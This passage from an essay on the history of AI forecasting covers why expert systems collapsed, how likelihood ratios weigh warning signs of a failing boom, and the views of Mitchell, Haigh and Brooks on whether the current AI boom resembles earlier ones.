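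Handwriting and translation needed different methods as well as faster machines. Bell Labs trained neural networks on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, and the cheque-reading machines of 1996 used the results. IBM began using statistics to translate in the late 1980s. Google launched a free statistical translation service in 2006 and began switching it to neural networks in 2016, nearly 60 years after the date Dostert predicted.

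Haigh remembers the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" from his student days. He credits them to Oettinger, and they made the same point as Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen. Grammar alone does not show that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, so most researchers concluded that someone would have to give programs the missing knowledge.

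IBM's speech group instead took its statistics about which words follow one another from a huge collection of text. Much of it came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 the group's program could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though far too slowly for dictation. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs a great deal of knowledge, but a program could learn much of it from text without anyone writing an encyclopedia for it.

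Brooks also reconsidered a forecast he had mocked in his 1988 column. Bernard Widrow, a Stanford professor, had predicted in 1962 that people would soon instruct neural networks in English instead of programming them. In 2025 Brooks called the prediction "directionally right", since language models now write programs, and admitted that he had overstated what Widrow said. He still thinks the prediction was unjustified when Widrow made it. Widrow was planning a machine with 1,500 adjustable weights, while current models have hundreds of billions.

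In chess, handwriting and translation, the warning signs were good reasons to reject forecasts of success within a few years, but not to think that machines would never succeed.

### Why expert systems collapsed

An expert system applies specialists' rules about one narrow subject. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, wrote down their rules, ran the program on test cases, and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. The best-known example, XCON, had 480 rules in its first release. It checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and worked out which parts each one needed.

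Expert systems had the commercial use that earlier symbolic AI had lacked. As Muehlhauser notes, one history estimates that the expert system XCON was saving Digital $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which saved it about $10 million a year, and 500 more in development. Nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group. Yet the industry had collapsed by the early 1990s, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999.

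Haigh's explanation, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), is that systems meant to replace experts required companies to hire new experts. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules and the software that ran them. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, which Digital could afford out of savings of $40 million. But DuPont's systems saved an average of about $100,000 each, so a company with one such system could barely have paid for one full-time specialist. A shortage of specialists also drove up their wages.

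The rules were also brittle, meaning they failed when a situation differed from what their authors had expected. Mitchell attributes this to missing common sense, which experts use without noticing and so never put into the rules. Faster computers did not help. DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved, but at the end of 1987 it abandoned the main project, a self-driving military vehicle.

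An observer in 1986 who checked only for customers and savings would have missed the problem. The published savings came from the best cases and left out much of the cost of keeping the rules up to date. That cost was the most useful warning sign, because it would rise with every new system, and neither faster computers nor more customers would reduce it.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a disputed idea, followed by impressive prototypes and start-up companies. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because one product could serve almost any business, whereas each expert system needed its own set of rules.

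Some people saw the trouble coming. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, described a worst case in which, within five years, DARPA's programme collapsed, every start-up failed and researchers renamed their projects to hide their connection with AI. He called this unlikely, but most of it happened. Some of the technology survived under other names. In the 1990s, for example, companies sold rule-based automation as "business logic".

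The collapse also differed in kind from the failure of the 1960s forecasts. Muehlhauser found that excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products, not human-level AI. Investors lost money because the products were too expensive to maintain, which is little evidence of when machines would match people.

### How much one sign should change a forecast

The table shows five warning signs for each of these cases, based on rough judgments of what an observer could have seen at the time. "Yes" means the sign was present.

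| Case | Confined to microworlds | No gain from more computation | Poor results in users' hands | No customers outside government | No fall in the cost of a useful result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI, 1965 | Yes | Mostly | Hardly tested | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Machine translation, 1966 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Expert systems, 1986 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Failed |
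| Neural networks, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Hardly tested | Yes | Yes | Succeeded decades later |
| Integrated circuits, 1963 | No | Does not apply | No | Yes | No | Succeeded |
| ARPANET, 1973 | No | Does not apply | No | Yes | No | Succeeded |
| Relational databases, 1975 | No | No | Hardly tested | Yes | No | Succeeded |

Statisticians use a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a warning sign suggests that a boom will fail. The ratio is the share of failed booms that had the sign divided by the share of successful booms that had it. Suppose someone studied ten failed booms and ten successful ones, and found poor results for users in eight of the failures and four of the successes. The likelihood ratio would be 80% divided by 40%, or 2.

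A forecaster multiplies the ratio by the odds of failure estimated before looking for the sign. If failure and success had seemed equally likely, finding the sign would raise the odds of failure to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. Not finding it would lower the chance of failure from 50% to 25%, because the sign would be missing from 20% of the failures and 60% of the successes, a ratio of one-third.

A ratio of 2 is useful but far from decisive. Two signs with that ratio would raise the odds to 4 to 1, but only if they were independent. High cost and a lack of customers often occur together because few people buy expensive things. If they always occurred together, finding both would be no more informative than finding one.

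The real cases cannot support ratios this precise. In the table, two of the three failures and all four successes lacked customers outside government, so the ratio is about 0.67. Taken literally, that ratio would make a lack of such customers a sign of success. This absurd result arises because integrated circuits and the ARPANET were included for being famous exceptions. A historian who picked forgotten inventions that nobody bought would get the opposite result.

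Three failed booms would be too few to show precisely how common a sign is, even if they were a fair sample. The cost of a useful result did not fall in any of the three. But if only 37% of all failed booms had this sign, three chosen at random would still all have it about one time in twenty.

The ratio also depends on whether "failure" refers to a method or a goal. Among the cases where a gain from computation applies, its absence preceded all three failures and one of the two successes, which gives a ratio of 2. That success was neural networks, but if the case is defined as the one-layer perceptron instead, it counts as a failure. The absence of a gain then precedes all four failures and not the one remaining success, so the ratio becomes infinite.

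A sign deserves more weight when there is a reason for it to predict failure in the particular case. Having to write every rule by hand slows progress, which explains both the limits of SHRDLU and the cost of expert systems. There is no similar reason to expect a technology to fail because the government was its first customer.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Several writers have compared the current boom with earlier ones. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in 2021 that AI had repeatedly alternated between periods of optimism and disappointment, and that this would probably continue. She quotes Claude Shannon, usually remembered as a doubter, as confidently expecting in 1961 that something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" would emerge within 10 or 15 years. That is hard to reconcile with the doubts he expressed the same year.

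Mitchell blames overconfidence on four mistaken assumptions:

1. Progress on a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence.
2. Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines.
3. Human words such as "understand" accurately describe what programs do. McDermott had suggested in 1976 that a programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" should call it "G0034" instead and see whether anyone is still impressed.
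4. Intelligence is all in the brain and can be separated from the body.

*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a forum post from the same year, praises her history but disputes much of the argument. The reviewer agrees that people often mistake a first step for most of the progress needed, but argues that methods that worked on one board game soon worked on others, and that the language model GPT-3 already seemed somewhat general. The reviewer also accepts that what is hard for humans differs from what is hard for machines, but thinks AI researchers learned this long ago. On the fourth point, the reviewer argues that even if the body contributes to thinking, AI might only need more computation, perhaps a hundred times as much.

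Evidence since 2021 supports the reviewer on the first assumption. In the planning tests, newer language models improved on every kind of problem at once, which the programs of the 1960s never did. Mitchell's second point has held up better. AI can solve some difficult mathematics problems, but in 2026 Brooks still knew of no laboratory robot that could find its way around almost any ordinary American home. Her third point also applies to benchmarks, which she says are often named after broad abilities that they barely test.

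Mitchell's main example was self-driving cars, which several companies had promised for 2020. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks reports that Waymo ran driverless taxis in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Its cars still send requests for help to remote staff, and during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many did so at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. The forecasts for 2020 were wrong, but Waymo had partly achieved the goal by 2025.

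### Haigh's comparison of two eras

Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) compares twentieth-century AI with current AI. In both eras, AI attracted plenty of hype, needed the fastest computers, and had only a loose connection with human thought, and the name "AI" covered an arbitrary collection of technologies. But AI has gone from mostly academic to mostly commercial, from relying on rules that people wrote to learning from data, and from rarely leaving the laboratory to being in wide use.

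Haigh is sceptical of the current boom, but his list supports the optimists more than the sceptics. The features that have stayed the same, such as hype and a vague name, also accompany technologies that succeed. Several features that have changed, including hand-written rules and a lack of practical use, were among the reasons earlier AI disappointed people.

Haigh also tested whether ChatGPT could reason, using a famous game-show puzzle. A contestant trying to win a car chooses one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. Haigh changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching does not help. In one, the host reveals the car. ChatGPT wrongly recommended switching every time, and Haigh concluded that it was only faking its reasoning.

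This was a clever test of a 2024 chatbot because a model that relied on the familiar wording would fail it. But it could not show what later models would do, and a memorised answer could not explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Haigh is more convincing when he warns that investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. Railways transformed the United States in the nineteenth century, yet overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. It now has higher sales and profits than it did then, but is no longer among the 50 most valuable companies.

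He also writes in his essay that in 2024 Elon Musk expected human-like AI within a year or two. By late 2026, no model that Epoch AI tested had met its standard for an employee on any task. The boldest forecasts have not come true on time, even though AI has progressed rapidly.

### Brooks and the replies to him

Brooks has spent 50 years in AI and robotics and helped found the company that makes the Roomba vacuum. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), he explains hype mainly by saying that people see a machine do one thing well and assume it can do everything a person with that skill could do. This describes the 1960s forecasts well. But he also wrote that language models cannot reason and can only predict likely next words. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 18 months later. The fact that a model produces its answers by predicting words turned out to be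 a poor guide to what it could achieve.

Brooks's warning of a downturn has not come true so far either. In January 2024 he wrote that "there may be yet another AI winter" just around the corner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Nearly three years later, AI companies have far more revenue and investment. He hedged the warning and gave no date, so it is hard to judge, like Minsky's old bet about machines that read print.

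Most of his other forecasts are much easier to check. In 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has graded every January since and plans to keep grading until 2050. One was that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he counts language models as fulfilling it, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. Many of his predictions state only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they are correct however late the event happens. Still, he was right to doubt that robots would soon help elderly people to wash or get out of bed.

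In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks argues that people confuse four processes that move at different speeds. Research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid demonstrations, while hype can spread in months. Even software typically takes twenty years or more to reach wide use, and a technology needs more than fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

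ChatGPT is hard to fit into this scheme because it launched in November 2022 and had over a billion weekly users within four years. Brooks could reasonably answer that trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one, and the small productivity gains so far support him. But slow adoption would only delay AI's effects, without stopping AI from reaching human ability.

When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks accused him of wrongly thinking that "this time is different" and of wanting to live at a special moment. People have often made that mistake, so a forecaster should start sceptical. But the history of neural networks, which Brooks himself says people "declared dead many times", shows that a method can fail for decades and then succeed when something specific changes. The best reply to Brooks is that what has changed is that current models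 improve with more computation, and their improvements carry over from one kind of problem to another.

That reply is strongest for mathematics and programming, where models can practise on problems whose answers can be checked, and much weaker for physical work. Brooks predicts that the hands of robots in everyday use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Anyone who now repeats Simon's forecast that machines will soon be able to do any work a person can do must disagree with Brooks.
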